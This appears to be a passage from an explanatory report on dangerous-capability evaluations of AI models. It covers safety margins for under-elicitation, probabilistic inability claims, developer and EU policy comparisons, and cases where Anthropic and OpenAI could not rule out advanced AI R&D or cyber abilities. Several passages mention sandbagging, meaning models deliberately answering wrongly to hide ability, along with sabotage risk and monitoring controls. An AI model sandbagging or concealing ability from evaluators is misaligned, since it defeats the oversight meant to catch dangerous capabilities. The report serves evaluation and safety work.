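None of these arguments removes all doubt, so evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for what they may have missed. METR's elicitation guidelines have evaluators state that any margin they have added is large enough. They claim that the model cannot do something only if the score plus the margin is below the danger threshold.

An evaluator can choose the margin by looking at how wrong earlier estimates were. Suppose they retest ten older models with newer methods, and the models score 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 26 points above their original estimates. A new model scores 50, and the threshold is 70. Adding the average gap of 6.3 points gives about 56, which looks safe. Adding the largest gap gives 76, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is past the threshold.

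The largest gap is a better choice because we can estimate the chance that the new model's gap exceeds it. If the new model's gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11, it has a one in 11 chance (about 9%) of being the largest. With *n* earlier gaps, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), so lowering it to 5% takes 19 retested models. Old models are so rarely retested that 19 comparable gaps would be hard to collect.

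The gaps must also come from similar tasks and similar starting set-ups. METR's scaffold work added eight points to GPT-4's score, while OpenAI's adapter added about 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort. A margin based on the first result would have been far too small for the second. And if none of the older models was hiding ability, their gaps can't show how large the margin should be for a model that is.

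Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a buffer in advance. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer and using 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It thought the resulting risk was low, but it replaced both numbers with more general requirements because it could not confidently predict the right buffer with its methods.

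Barnett and Thiergart object to buffers for a different reason. A buffer works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, and a new elicitation method could bring out both at once.

### Guarantees and probabilities

With a margin, an inability claim becomes a statement about probability. A strict guarantee would mean that no permitted procedure will ever make the model succeed. Such a guarantee is sometimes possible when the system's design determines what the model can do. If a scaffold passes only the first 1,000 words of a report to a model, the model can only guess about a detail that appears only in word 2,000. No prompt can change this, because the model receives the same text whatever word 2,000 is. But the guarantee applies only to that scaffold and would not hold for one that passes the report in pieces.

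A probabilistic bound is weaker but covers more. For example, a developer might say that a skilled team with $1 million and two years has at most a 5% chance of getting a model past a certain threshold. If the chance were higher, the developer would treat the model as though it had already crossed the threshold.

No single case can refute such a statement, but a series of cases can. If a developer makes 20 of these claims and four turn out to be wrong, the 5% figure is probably too low, because at least four failures would occur less than 2% of the time if that figure were right. The developer therefore has to record its claims and check them later. This record helps with ordinary obstacles but is a poor guide to deliberate concealment, because nobody may ever discover which claims were wrong.

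### What the rules require

Developers' policies are less specific about elicitation than these calculations require. The table compares the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models.

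| Rules | Effort during tests | Allowance for what tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no standard for elicitation | No fixed margin; regular reports argue why the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | State-of-the-art tests, with any one-time elicitation treated as a lower bound | "Appropriate safety margins" of no stated size |
| Google | Appropriate scaffolds, computing power and other aids | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level |
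| EU Code | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what likely misusers could do | A safety margin that takes possible under-elicitation into account |

None of the four specifies a number of attempts, a token budget or the size of the margin. The EU Code comes closest to defining an allowed effort, because it ties the tests to the people who might misuse the model. In 2024 Anthropic similarly required tests to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, but its current policy calls for a convincing overall argument instead. The change lets evaluators keep up with new methods, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that they tried too little.

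OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about sandbagging. It proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or setting a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. That bound is difficult to calculate when the model gives wrong answers on purpose.

Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own evaluators do, and says that its tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort than it does into using its models to speed up AI development. Its own progress can therefore serve as evidence of what the models can do. This is sensible because thousands of hours of ordinary work may reveal more than a short test, but it assumes that the models perform at their full ability during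 that work.

### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its "AI R&D-4" threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, which its policy required only for models past the threshold.

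OpenAI had to give up such a claim six months later. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company had not shown that Astra could do this, but the evidence from preliminary tests and expert assessments was strong enough that it would no longer say the model couldn't.

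OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of the model's weights. It monitored Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, but continued development under the new controls. The 2025 framework had called for a complete halt if a model reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the difference between saying that a model "has reached" the threshold and saying that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it has may matter a great deal in practice.

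GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. This suggests that OpenAI was right not to rely on a claim about what the model couldn't do, though it doesn't show that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold.
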